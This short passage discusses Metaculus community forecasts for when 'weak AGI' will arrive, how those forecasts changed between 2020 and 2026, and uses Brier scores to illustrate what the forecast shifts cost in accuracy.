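In February 2021, Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance of weak AGI by 2029. In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 75% chance by 1 November 2029. If the 2026 forecast is right, the August 2020 median of 2032 was somewhat late and the October 2021 median of 2047 was very late. But this comparison uses one Metaculus forecast to judge others, and weak AGI arriving by 2029 would not by itself prove the 25% forecast wrong, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time.

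The Brier score gives a rough measure of how much the reversal could hurt the forecast's accuracy. Between February and October 2021, the chance of weak AGI by 2047 fell from about 62% to 50%. That change will have worsened the score from 0.14 to 0.25 if a system passes by then, and improved it from 0.38 to 0.25 if none does. The move would have looked reasonable to users in 2021 if they thought weak AGI by 2047 was only slightly more likely than not, but weak AGI by then now looks much more likely than that.

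Metaculus users have sometimes predicted dates that were too early as well. In 2023, The Decoder reported that their median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026, and that date passed without any system meeting the criteria.
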